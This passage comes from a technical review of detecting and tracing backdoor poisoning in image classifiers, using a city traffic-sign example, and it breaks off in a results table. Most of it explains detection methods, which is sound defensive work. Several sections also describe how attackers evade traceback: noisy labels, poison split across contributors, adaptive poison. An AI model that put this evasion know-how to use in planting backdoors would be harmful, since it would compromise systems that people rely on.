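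They replace the median test with one that takes the number of pairs into account. Each pair's score r is 1 divided by the size of its change, so an unusually small change gives a high score. They fit a probability distribution to the scores that clean pairs would have, leaving out the K − 1 highest scores, since a backdoor with one target label could account for that many. If G(r) is the probability that a clean pair scores below r, the chance that at least one of all the pairs would score as high as the observed maximum is

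p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

They report a backdoor if p is below 0.05. Suppose only one clean pair in 1,000 would score as high as the city's highest pair. With 90 pairs, p is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or about 0.09, which is too high for the city to report a backdoor. If only one clean pair in 10,000 would score that high, p would be about 0.009, and the city would report one.

The next table shows how often each of the two methods reached the right conclusion on CIFAR-10 networks. Each row covers 25 networks, and the ranges cover several versions of each method.

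| Networks | Pair test | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor for one class, four altered pixels | 92–100% | 36–56% |
| Backdoor for one class, faint pattern over the image | 92% | 16–64% |
| Backdoor for nine classes, faint pattern over the image | 100% | 88–100% |
| No backdoor | 100% | 72–96% |

Neural Cleanse missed many of the single-class backdoors, as expected, and gave false alarms on 4% to 28% of the clean networks. The pair test gave no false alarms, but with only 25 clean networks, its actual rate could be as high as 11%. The comparison also favors the pair test because Xiang and colleagues designed it for the faint patterns used here. They leave visible objects, such as glasses, to a separate method.

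The pair test identifies the target label more reliably than the source class. In these experiments, the attacker wanted the model to label only cars as trucks, but the trigger often worked on other vehicles or animals too. Some classes are naturally easy to confuse, so a small change can turn one into the other even without an attack. Xiang and colleagues describe a correction based on how often the model already confuses the two classes.

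A high score is much stronger evidence of poisoning if the city already knows which pair to test from an observed failure. For example, the model may have read a stop sign as "speed limit". In the example above, a score that only one clean pair in 1,000 would reach has a p-value of 0.001 for a pair chosen in advance, instead of 0.09 for the highest of 90. The city would still have to score other pairs to learn which scores are normal.

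None of this helps if the attack uses no trigger. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) point out that attacks on one or a few chosen inputs evade detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger. For example, a model might misread a particular stop sign image because of a feature collision attack, and a normal result from Neural Cleanse would not rule that out.

### Maps of the boundary

Both methods above need access to the model's internal calculations, but a regulator might only be able to submit photographs and see the resulting labels. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this situation that draws two-dimensional maps of the decision boundary.

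Each map starts with three clean photographs, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Since a photograph is a list of numbers, it is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and three points define a flat plane. Every point on the plane has the form

x₁ + a·e₁ + b·e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are two directions at right angles within the plane, and a and b are the map's coordinates. The program lays a grid of 100 × 100 points over the plane, extending well beyond the three photographs, and asks the model to label each one. Giving each label its own colour produces the map.

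The labels of the three photographs usually cover large areas of a clean model's map. If the model has a backdoor, these areas tend to shrink and the target label fills much of the space around them. Su and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut, which can make even a small movement away from a clean photograph lead into the target label's region.

They measure the effect in two ways. One is the share of the map covered by the labels of the three photographs. The other is Rényi entropy, which is low when a few labels dominate. If p_i is the share of the map with label i, the entropy is

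H = log(Σ p_i¹⁰) / (1 − 10)

With natural logarithms, five labels that each cover a fifth of the map give an entropy of 1.61. If one label covers 90%, the entropy is about 0.12. Su and colleagues average each measure over 20 maps.

The comparison between the area measure and Neural Cleanse uses AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen model with a backdoor as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table covers seven kinds of backdoor, including some that an attacker plants by altering the model directly.

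| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: average | Neural Cleanse: worst attack | Area measure: average | Area measure: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| German traffic signs | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The maps require 60 clean photographs, and on CIFAR-10 they took 37 seconds per model, compared with about four minutes for Neural Cleanse. But they also require 200,000 answers from the model, which a vendor might refuse to provide. An inspector must also choose a cutoff, which AUROC does not specify. Su and colleagues choose one using models they already know to be clean or poisoned, but an outside inspector may not have comparable models.

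When a backdoor has one target label, that label usually covers the largest area of the map, in some cases 80% to 90%. The entropy measure fails when there are many target labels, because no single one dominates. Both measures work less well at a poisoning rate of 1% than at the 10% used in the main tests. WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, enlarged the areas around clean photographs while the other attacks shrank them, so an inspector who looked only for small areas would have missed it.

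### Searching the training data for the trigger

Even if the city knows that "speed limit" is the target label, it still has 100,000 photographs to examine. A reconstructed trigger could narrow the search, but comparing pixels may not work because the reconstruction can look different from the original. In one of the models that Wang and colleagues examined, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstructed one had a size of 311 and was in another part of the image. The two triggers were more similar in their effect on hidden activations than in their appearance. Across the six models, the activations most closely linked to the backdoor were 3 to 7 times as high on images with the reconstructed trigger as on clean images.

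Shan and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse for traceback by flagging training examples whose activations pointed in nearly the same direction as those the recovered trigger produced. They set the similarity cutoff using a small set of clean data.

| Backdoor attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| Patch, ImageNet | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| Optimised patch, faces | 94.8% | 97.4% |
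| Glasses, faces | 0% | 0% |
| Altered features, malware | 0% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse recovered no trigger to search for in the last two attacks. The first result is better than spectral signatures achieved on the same attack, but it also comes from a dataset with 10% poison. The first result implies a false positive rate of about 0.14%. At the same rates, the city would flag 241 of its 250 poisoned photographs and about 1,400 clean ones, for a precision of 15%.

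The recovered trigger could also be the honest supplier's date stamp, in which case the search would lead the city to that supplier's photographs.

### Testing examples one at a time

Other methods check each training example for the shortcut without first reconstructing a trigger. STRIP (2019) blends the example with several clean images and checks how much the model's answer varies. The answer should vary when a clean photograph of a speed-limit sign is blended with pictures of other signs, but a doctored photograph may keep the label "speed limit" because the white square still shows through.

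Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of about 10%. It found all the poison from a simple patch attack but only half from TaCT, the source-specific attack. Against Adap-Patch, it found 0.5% of the poison, so it was about 20 times as likely to flag a clean image as a poisoned one. In Adap-Patch, the attacker also supplies correctly labeled images that carry the trigger. These train the network not to rely on the trigger alone, so blending a poisoned image with other images changes the network's prediction more easily.

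Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, instead look for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, again uses a mask m, but here the mask marks the pixels to keep and random noise δ replaces the rest:

x_cp = m · x + (1 − m) · δ

The program looks for a mask that makes

‖f(x) − f(x_cp)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m)

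as small as possible. The first term measures how much the model's output f changes. The second counts the pixels kept, and the third, total variation, discourages ragged masks. An ordinary speed-limit photograph should need much of the sign, while a doctored one may need only the square. Examples with the smallest masks are the suspects.

The masks were small even for triggers that covered the whole image. In eight such attacks, Huang and colleagues cut the trigger down to about 40% of the image, and the poison still planted the backdoor almost as well. On training sets with 5% poison, the method's average AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. But if the mask sizes of clean and poisoned examples followed bell curves of equal width, finding 90% of the poison at an AUROC of 0.96 would mean flagging about 10% of the clean data, or 100,000 of the city's photographs.

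The masks may be more useful for examining observed failures. If the city has collected several misread stop signs, it can compute a mask for each and compare them. If the masks all mark the same corner, the pattern there is a candidate trigger, and the city can look for it in the training photographs.

Small masks also occur in unpoisoned data. Huang and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that predicted gender from photographs of celebrities. Among the images with the smallest masks, blond hair and heavy makeup were the features most closely tied to the prediction. The classifier had learned a shortcut from a bias in the dataset.

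### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues argue that defenders should not train a model in the ordinary way and then hope that the poison stands out. The city controls the training process and can use it to separate the two kinds of photograph. Their method, confusion training, deliberately ruins the model's ability to recognise ordinary signs while leaving the backdoor intact. It needs a small set of photographs known to be free of triggers, and works as follows:

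1. Train a network on all the untrusted photographs as usual.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One contains untrusted photographs with the labels they came with, and the other contains clean photographs with random wrong labels.
3. Give the second batch much more weight, and draw new wrong labels at every step so that the network can't memorise them.
4. Flag each untrusted photograph to which the resulting network still gives the label in the dataset.

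The combined loss is

(L_untrusted + (λ − 1) L_confusion) / λ

so a large λ lets the wrong labels dominate. The network soon loses the connection between the shape of a sign and its label, and it gets most ordinary photographs wrong. The clean photographs contain no white squares, however, so nothing in the second batch contradicts the rule that a white square means "speed limit". The doctored photographs keep their label, and the city flags them. In practice, Qi and colleagues repeat the process several times, each time dropping the photographs that the network fits worst, and they flag examples only under labels that look like targets.

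The table shows their results on German traffic signs, with recall followed by the false positive rate. The last three attacks are designed to hide the poison among clean activations, which is why SPECTRE, the method based on whitened activations, failed on them.

| Attack | Confusion training | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% / 0% | 98.4% / 7.1% |
| Faint image blended over the photograph | 100% / 0.4% | 98.7% / 8.1% |
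| TaCT | 98.5% / 2.4% | 0% / 5.5% |
| Adap-Patch | 94.2% / 2.6% | 0% / 3.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 98.3% / 1.6% | 0% / 3.5% |

Confusion training also found more than 99% of the poison in a malware dataset. In tests by Shan and colleagues, Neural Cleanse recovered no trigger on this kind of data. However, confusion training wrongly flagged 3% of the clean files, and because only 1% of the dataset was poisoned, only about a quarter of the flagged files were poisoned.

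The method assumes that the network can still learn the backdoor after losing the ordinary patterns. Qi and colleagues tried to break this assumption with a backdoor that makes the network label each class as the next one, so the wrong label depends on the image's true class. Recall fell to 86.6% with this backdoor, and was 83.6% when the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds no foreign pattern for the network to learn.

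Results also depend on the network and the clean images. Two of the four network designs tested often failed. With 250 clean images instead of 2,000, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose as high as 21%, because so few images could not disrupt everything the network had learned about ordinary objects. If a poisoned image got into the clean set, the random labels would also start to disrupt the backdoor.

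The lowest false positive rate on a large dataset was about 0.1%, on ImageNet with 1% poison. That may be partly because ImageNet has 1,000 labels. Each covers only about 0.1% of the images, so even flagging every clean image under one label would give a rate that low. In the city's data, "speed limit" alone covers 10%. If the city achieved 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 clean photographs along with nearly all of the 250 poisoned ones. Its staff could inspect that many by hand, but four out of five would be clean.

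## Removing groups of data and replaying the failure

A photograph can look suspicious without having caused the failure. The city can test this more directly by taking the suspicious photographs out of the training data and giving the model the misread stop sign again. If the model now reads "stop", the failure depended on some of the removed photographs. Shan and colleagues built their traceback method, Poison Forensics, around this test. It starts with one observed failure and the whole training set, then discards groups of data that didn't contribute to the failure until only the responsible examples remain.

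### Why test groups

Removing one photograph at a time reveals little, because poisoned photographs work as a group. If 100 doctored photographs are enough to plant the white-square backdoor and the dishonest supplier delivered 250, the failure disappears only when the city removes at least 151 of them together.

Shan and colleagues therefore test whether a whole group of data can be removed without weakening the failure. This requires only a yes-or-no answer, rather than a measure of how much each example contributed. It works if most of the poison falls into one group, so the first task is to find a good way to group the data.

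### Grouping by gradient

Poison Forensics describes each training example x by a gradient:

g(x) = ∇_W L(x, u; θ)

W stands for the weights of the network's final layer, and u is a label meaning "nothing learned", which gives every answer the same probability (10% each if there are ten labels). The gradient therefore describes how the final layer would have to change for the model to undo what it has learned about x. Examples from which the model learned the same thing should have similar gradients.

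With cross-entropy loss, this gradient works out as

g(x) = (p − u) hᵀ

where p is the list of probabilities that the network gives for x, and h is the list of activations just before the final layer. In an earlier example, an ordinary speed-limit photograph had the activations (5, 0) and a doctored stop sign had (0, 5). If the network is almost certain that both are speed limits, p − u is about 0.9 for that label. The part of the gradient belonging to "speed limit" is then (4.5, 0) for the ordinary photograph and (0, 4.5) for the doctored one.

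The special label also avoids the low-loss penalty that gives well-learned poison low scores in other gradient methods. When p is 0.999, the factor is −0.001 for an example's own label and 0.899 for "nothing learned".

Shan and colleagues think these gradients could separate the poison in the TaCT attack, where activations could not, because gradients measure each example's effect on the model's parameters. But the network computes p from h, so the formula adds no information that the activations lack. It may only rescale the activations in a way that suits the clustering program.

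### Unlearning a group

The program uses a fast version of k-means to split the examples into two clusters. It then has to find out how the model would behave without one of them, D₁. Training a new model for every test would take too long, so the program continues training the existing one to make

Σ L(x, u; θ) over D₁ + Σ L(x, y; θ) over the rest of the data

as small as possible. The first sum teaches the model to be unsure about everything in D₁, and the second keeps its answers on the other examples. Shan and colleagues call this functional unlearning. Unlearning methods designed for privacy law can guarantee that a person's data has left no trace, but they are slow and get worse as the amount of data grows. Functional unlearning offers no such guarantee.

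Let f be the failing photograph with its wrong label, θ the original parameters and θ⁻ the parameters after unlearning. The program discards D₁ as innocent if

L(f; θ⁻) ≤ L(f; θ)

which means that the model is at least as confident of the wrong answer as before. The whole procedure is:

1. Calculate g(x) for every training example.
2. Split the remaining suspects into two clusters.
3. Unlearn a cluster from the original model and replay the failure.
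4. Discard the cluster if the loss on the failure does not rise. Otherwise, test the other cluster.
5. Repeat from step 2 with whatever remains, and stop when neither cluster can be discarded.

The examples left at the end are the suspected poison. Discarded examples are no longer suspected but stay in the training data, so every test compares the original model with a version that lacks only one cluster.

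The next table gives the average loss on the failure for two attacks on CIFAR-10. The percentages are the corresponding probabilities of the wrong answer.

| Model | Patch backdoor | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 (91%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| After unlearning an innocent cluster | 0.02 (98%) | 0.39 (68%) |
| After unlearning a poisoned cluster | 6.91 (0.1%) | 8.81 (0.01%) |

The two outcomes are so far apart that the program hardly needs a cut-off. A model that gave ten labels equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. The much higher losses in the last row suggest that the model was again recognising the object itself.

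### Why the loss falls without innocent data

Unlearning clean data makes the model more confident in the wrong answer because poison then makes up a larger share of the data it learned from. If the city removed 500,000 clean photographs, its 250 poisoned ones would go from 0.025% of the data to 0.05%.

Shan and colleagues prove a version of this. Let α be the clean share of the training data, and let L_c and L_p be a model's average loss on clean and poisoned inputs. Ideal training gives the model F that minimises αL_c + (1 − α)L_p. After the removal, the clean share is α⁻ and ideal training gives F⁻. Since each model is the best for its own mixture,

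αL_c(F) + (1 − α)L_p(F) ≤ αL_c(F⁻) + (1 − α)L_p(F⁻)

α⁻L_c(F⁻) + (1 − α⁻)L_p(F⁻) ≤ α⁻L_c(F) + (1 − α⁻)L_p(F)

Multiplying the first line by α⁻ and the second by α, then adding them, cancels the clean losses and leaves

(α − α⁻)(L_p(F) − L_p(F⁻)) ≥ 0

If removing a group lowers the loss on poisoned inputs, the clean share of the remaining data can't have risen, so the group was no more poisoned than the data as a whole.

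That does not mean the group contained no poisons. Suppose one cluster holds 600,000 of the city's photographs, including 50 poisons, and the other holds 400,000, including 200. Removing the first cluster raises the poisoning rate from 0.025% to 0.05%. The loss should not rise, so the program would discard the first cluster as clean despite its 50 poisons. Shan and colleagues report that this did not happen in their experiments, where the discarded clusters always contained only clean data. The proof also assumes ideal training on unlimited data. A second version covers limited data but needs a convex loss, which deep networks don't have, so the case for the method depends on how it performs in tests.

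### Results

Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 failures for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. The times are for one older-model GPU.

| Attack | Dataset | Poisoning rate | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Patch | ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Optimised patch | Faces (2.6 million) | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
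| Glasses | Faces (762) | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Altered features | Malware | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

These results are much better than the adapted detectors achieved on the glasses, malware and clean-label attacks. They also hold at low poisoning rates. In the fifth row, the attacker used only about five poisoned images out of 50,000, and the method wrongly flagged a clean image about once every 13 traces.

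It's hard to say what precision the city could expect. The first row implies a false positive rate of about 0.055%, at which the method would flag roughly 550 clean photographs along with 247 poisons, a precision of 31%. Precision would be 75% at the rate in the malware row and above 99% at the rate in the fifth row. The estimates differ so much because the method evaluates groups, so it flags clean examples that end up in the same cluster as the poison, and the number of such examples need not grow in proportion to the dataset.

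The patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 took 3.2 rounds on average, and the other dirty-label attacks took between 3.1 and 4.0. Bullseye Polytope, a clean-label attack, took 10.7 on CIFAR-10. Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to clean-label poison lying closer to clean data, but the poison's rarity would also explain much of the difference. If every round halved the list of suspects, isolating a tenth of the data would take 3.3 rounds and isolating one example in 10,000 would take 13.3. The city, with one poisoned photograph in 4,000, should expect about 12 rounds.

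The ImageNet traces, on 1.28 million images, took 2 to 3.5 hours. To save time, the program uses only the final layer's weights, and for large networks only a random 1% of them. Keeping 0.1% or 5% instead made almost no difference. In the slowest test, clustering took 83% of the time, and sharing the work among five machines cut the total from 209 minutes to about 50.

Most of the missed poison probably had little effect. In the glasses experiment, removing the poisoned photographs that the method had missed lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs lowered it by 1.02%. Recall also rose when the attacker could alter images more strongly. For Bullseye Polytope, recall was 94.9% with very faint changes, which made the attack work 29% of the time. With stronger changes, the attack worked 98% of the time and recall was 99.4%.

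### Telling poisoning from other failures

The first round also helps show whether the model was poisoned. A model might instead misread a stop sign because snow covers half of it, or because someone altered the photograph in an evasion attack. Shan and colleagues reason that such errors depend on the details of everything the model has learned, so unlearning either cluster of data should disturb them. In a poisoned model, one cluster contains no poison, and the program can discard it because unlearning it leaves the failure as strong as before. If the program can't discard either cluster in the first round, it therefore reports that poisoning did not cause the failure.

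For each of the five datasets, they tested the program on 100 ordinary errors and 100 altered inputs from each of four kinds of evasion attack. It correctly attributed none of the 2,500 failures to poisoning. If these failures are typical, its real rate of false alarms is probably no higher than about 0.1%.

However, the ordinary errors were misclassified test images picked at random, and few of those are likely to come from one identifiable group of training examples. An error caused by the honest supplier's date stamp would be harder to distinguish from poisoning. If that supplier's photographs taught the model to connect a white mark with "speed limit", unlearning the other half of the data would leave the error in place, and the program would treat the error as poisoning.

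The program could also wrongly clear the case if the poison is spread over both clusters in the first round, because unlearning either one may then raise the loss. If this happens in a later round, the search stops early and leaves many clean photographs in the final group. The city should therefore check the size of that group. Its staff can inspect every photograph in a group of 300, which makes it far more useful than a group of 30,000.

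### Attackers who prepare for traceback

Shan and colleagues tested attackers who knew the training data, the model and the traceback method. Some moved their poison closer to the clean data or added harmless examples to fill the gap between poison and clean data. Others split the poison into two separate clusters or put two different triggers on the same input. Most of these changes damaged the attack before they did much to hide it. When one attacker added 10,000 harmless examples to the face dataset, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%, while the traceback's precision was still 94.1%. Recall stayed above 92% even when the attacker poisoned half of the data.

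All of these attacks try to confuse the clustering. Other researchers have since found ways to attack the unlearning step too.

### Where unlearning differs from retraining

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) studies traceback for organisations that train a model together without showing each other their data. Camel, an existing method for this setting, takes one contributor at a time, unlearns all of their data and checks whether the failure goes away. It uses the same kind of approximate unlearning as Poison Forensics but groups the data by contributor.

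The most exact way to remove a contributor's data is to train a new model without it, but Rose and colleagues prove that in an idealised case this test can fail completely if two contributors hold the same poison. If one model fits both the clean data and the poison as well as possible, it is also the best model for any mixture that contains both. Removing one of the two contributors changes only the proportions of the mixture, so the retrained model still has the backdoor and both contributors look innocent. Ten suppliers who had split the city's 250 poisoned photographs between them could escape detection in the same way.

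Approximate unlearning copes better because it does more than take data away. It teaches the model to be unsure about the removed poison, which weakens the backdoor even while other copies remain. Rose and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the trigger never appears in clean data. If the model gives the target label a probability p on a triggered input, unlearning a share s of the poison changes this to

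p + s(1/C − p)

where C is the number of labels. With ten labels, p = 0.999 and a quarter of the poison unlearned, the probability falls to 0.774. The loss rises from 0.001 to 0.26, which is easy to notice, whereas exact retraining might have shown no change. The formula leaves out a lot: with all the poison unlearned it predicts a loss of 2.3, while Shan and colleagues measured 6.91.

Poison Forensics probably depends on this difference between exact retraining and approximate unlearning. In its last rounds, nearly all of the suspected data is poison, and the program splits it into two clusters that may each be enough to sustain the backdoor. If the program retrained exactly without one cluster, the failure would remain, so it would treat half of the poison as clean and drop it from the search. With approximate unlearning, removing either cluster raises the loss, and the search stops.

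An attacker can also exploit the difference. The loss rises sharply only because the model starts out almost certain of the wrong answer. Rose and colleagues designed a backdoor in which many of the poisoned examples carry random labels, so the model only slightly prefers the target label when it sees the trigger. If p, the probability of the target label, is 0.15, unlearning a quarter of the poison lowers it to 0.1375, and the loss rises only from 1.90 to 1.98. Unlearning an honest contributor's data could easily change the loss by as much.

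In a second attack, the trigger makes the model label objects from each class as a different class, so the failure depends on the model recognising the object. Unlearning an honest contributor's data makes the model worse at recognising objects, which weakens the failure and makes the contributor look guilty.

Rose and colleagues tried these attacks on CIFAR-10 with ten contributors and ranked the contributors by an unlearning score similar to Camel's. The table shows the average precision of the ranking, which is 1 when every dishonest contributor comes before every honest one. The last column gives the average for ten contributors in random order.

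| Dishonest contributors | Ordinary backdoor | Noisy labels | Noisy labels and changed classes | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With noisy labels and four dishonest contributors, the unlearning scores were hardly better than chance. When the attacker combined both tricks, they were that poor with any number of dishonest contributors. UTrace, which scores contributors by gradient similarity, stayed above 0.99 throughout.

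Unlearning also wrongly flagged innocent contributors for the ordinary backdoor, even though its ranking was perfect. Rose and colleagues set a cut-off meant to flag 0.1% of innocent contributors, but it flagged 2.5% when there was one dishonest contributor. The loss on the failure was so close to zero that unlearning clean data could change it by several orders of magnitude. But unlearning outperformed UTrace against Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor, with ranking scores of at least 0.98 compared with about 0.89.

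These experiments did not test Poison Forensics. Spreading poison over several contributors should be less of a problem for it, because it groups examples by gradient and would put copies from ten suppliers in the same cluster. Noisy labels could be a serious problem, though. If p is close to u on the poisoned examples, then (p − u)hᵀ is close to zero, and the poison would be mixed in with any clean photographs that the model is unsure about. The replay would then give only a faint signal even if the clustering succeeded.

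### When the unlearning itself fails

A removal test can also wrongly rule out the poisoned cluster if the program unlearns it badly, because the failure will persist. *Position* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Pawelczyk and colleagues gave existing unlearning methods exactly the poisoned examples to remove. Across several attacks and types of model, the methods often failed to remove the bad behaviour. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that traces of the attack remain in the model's representations and decision boundary.

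*MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods, again with the poison known in advance, and found that their success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. One method could remove 2,500 mislabelled images from a CIFAR-10 model but damaged its ordinary accuracy when there were 5,000. Poison Forensics has to unlearn far larger groups, since its first clusters may each contain half of the training data. But the unlearning only has to show whether one failure gets stronger or weaker, which is a lower standard than producing a usable model.

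Repairing a model is harder still when the investigator has found only part of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining from scratch then fails, because the remaining poison plants the trigger again. Their method starts from the known poison and tries to unlearn the whole trigger. It reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on. If the city's model still fails after retraining, the removed photographs could still have been poisoned, because they may have been only a third of the poison.

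### Related methods

Several other methods work with groups of data but drop or change the removal test. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) traces clean-label attacks on images. It takes the training images whose label matches the model's wrong prediction, keeps the k whose activations are closest to the failing image's, and splits these into two clusters with k-means. It then blames the cluster whose centre is closer to the failing image, on the assumption that the attacker deliberately placed the poison near that image. This takes much less computation than unlearning, but it relies entirely on distance to decide which images to blame.

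Abomakhleb and colleagues report 99% precision and 95% recall against Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, with k set to 25. Those figures need caution because the poison made up 10% or 20% of the training data, at least a thousand times the rate that Shan and colleagues used for the same attack. A search of 25 images can't find most of several thousand poisons, so the recall presumably counts only the poisons among those 25. The descriptions of the method also conflict, since the printed algorithm flags the cluster that is farther away. When Abomakhleb and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained the model, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 98.2%. This shows that the removed images had done damage, but a targeted attack such as Bullseye Polytope normally doesn't affect ordinary accuracy, so the experiment may not represent the attack well.

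Severi, Boboila and colleagues protect security software, such as malware classifiers, from clean-label backdoors by clustering the training data on a few carefully chosen features. Their method then scores the clusters and isolates suspicious ones step by step. It works during training, so it doesn't need an observed failure to replay.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) applies the removal test to whole datasets. It unlearns each training dataset in turn and measures how the model's performance on a test set changes. A faster version unlearns the test set instead and measures which training datasets the model then handles worse. The city could unlearn the misread stop sign once and check which of the twenty deliveries the model then handles worse, instead of unlearning each delivery separately. The faster version is more sensitive to settings such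 as the learning rate and batch size, so the city would have to try it first on a backdoor it had planted itself.

### Removal compared with similarity

A similarity score can't establish whether a photograph caused the failure or only resembles those that did. Suppose an honest supplier photographed some speed-limit signs in front of a white van. The network may process the corner of the van much as it processes the trigger, so these photographs could get high influence scores for the misread stop sign. The city can test this by retraining the model without them. If the sign is still misread, they weren't necessary for the failure. If the model classifies the sign correctly when trained without the 250 doctored photographs instead, the city has evidence that those photographs caused the failure.

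Before accusing anyone, the city should confirm any result from approximate unlearning by training new models from scratch. It needs several, because training starts from random values and a weak failure may appear or disappear by chance. It also needs control runs that remove the same number of randomly chosen speed-limit photographs instead of the suspect ones. The evidence is strong if the failure disappears in nearly every run without the suspect photographs and persists in nearly every control run. This much training is practical for one accused group, but not for every cluster in the search.

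Even then, the result applies only to the group as a whole. If the group contains the 250 doctored photographs and 50 innocent ones, removing all 300 fixes the failure just as well. The city can try putting the 50 back while leaving the others out. The model would still read "stop", but it would probably do the same if the 50 were poisoned but too few to cause the failure alone. At that point, it may be more informative to look at the photographs or compare their similarity scores, which don't depend on how many copies remain.

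## Scoring contributors and avoiding false accusations

After scoring every photograph, the city must decide which of its twenty suppliers to suspect, and suppliers are harder to judge than photographs. The dishonest supplier's 250 poisoned photographs make up only 0.5% of its delivery, so its average score hardly differs from the others'. If ten suppliers share the poison, each has only 25 bad photographs. An honest supplier that photographs mostly speed-limit signs can also look suspicious, because its photographs push the model towards "speed limit" more than the others' do. Wrongly accusing a supplier is also more serious than wrongly discarding a photograph, because it could end a contract or start a lawsuit.

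### Judging contributors by their most suspicious examples

Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for organisations, such as hospitals, that train a model together using secure multi-party computation. Each organisation splits its data into random-looking pieces and sends them to different servers, which can then train a model jointly although none of them can read the data. UTrace reveals a score for each contributor but keeps the scores of individual examples secret, because those might show whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. The city could use the same method on its own photographs:

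1. At regular intervals during training, save a checkpoint and the gradient of every training example.
2. When someone reports a failure, calculate the gradient of the failing input, with its wrong label, at each checkpoint.
3. Give each training example its GAS score, which adds up the cosine similarities between the two gradients over the checkpoints.
4. Give each contributor the average score of its k highest-scoring examples.
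5. Accuse any contributor whose score is abnormally high compared with the others.

If S_i(1) is the highest example score of contributor i, S_i(2) the second highest and so on, the contributor's score is

s_i = (S_i(1) + S_i(2) + … + S_i(k)) / k

Suppose a contributor has 1,000 examples, of which 10 are poisons that score 0.9 and the rest score 0. The average over all 1,000 is 0.009, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between contributors. Averaging only the k highest scores, with k = 10, gives the contributor a score of 0.9.

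The best k depends on the attack, which the investigator doesn't know in advance. Rose and colleagues used k = 32 for CIFAR-10. When four contributors shared the poison for a patch backdoor, UTrace found nearly all of them with k = 32 but fewer than 40% with k = 64. For another attack, it found the most poisoners with k = 256. Rose and colleagues say that a large k lets clean examples dominate the score. That can't be the full explanation for the patch backdoor, because each of the four contributors had about 625 poisoned images, far more than 64. Perhaps only some of the poison closely matches any one failure.

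The number of examples a contributor supplies also matters, because more examples give more chances of a high score. If the scores of clean examples follow a bell curve, the top 32 of 1,000 average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 32 of 100,000 average about 3.7. The city's suppliers each delivered 50,000 photographs, so the city can compare their scores directly. A group of large and small hospitals would have to correct for the difference in size.

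Saving a gradient for every example at every checkpoint takes a lot of space. UTrace usually keeps only the part of the gradient that belongs to the network's last layer, which for the CIFAR-10 network is 5,130 numbers, and compresses it to 64 with a random projection. This means multiplying the gradient by a matrix G with 64 rows, whose entries come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/64. For any two gradients u and v, the inner product is then correct on average:

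E[(Gu) · (Gv)] = u · v

With a single projection, the estimated cosine between two gradients at right angles is typically off by about 1/√64, or 0.125. UTrace draws a new matrix at each checkpoint so that the errors partly cancel. Over 50 equally weighted checkpoints, the typical error of the average falls to about 0.018. At four bytes per number, the compressed gradients of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images take up 0.64 GB instead of 51 GB, and those of the city's million photographs would take up 12.8 GB. Contributors also don't have to supply their data again for each trace, which helps if privacy law has required them to delete it.

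To set the cut-off, Rose and colleagues trained models on clean data, scored the contributors for ordinary errors, and chose a level that would accuse 0.1% of innocent contributors. With twenty suppliers, the city would still falsely accuse someone in about 2% of its traces of ordinary errors.

### Results with one to four guilty contributors

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and ten contributors, with the poison divided among one to four of them. In the subpopulation attack, the attacker mislabels training images that resemble a chosen group of test images. Sleeper Agent and Witches' Brew are clean-label attacks. The table shows the percentage of guilty contributors found by UTrace, then by an unlearning score similar to Camel's.

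| Attack | Poisoning rate | 1 guilty | 2 guilty | 3 guilty | 4 guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 5% | 99.8 / 100 | 99.4 / 100 | 99.0 / 100 | 95.5 / 100 |
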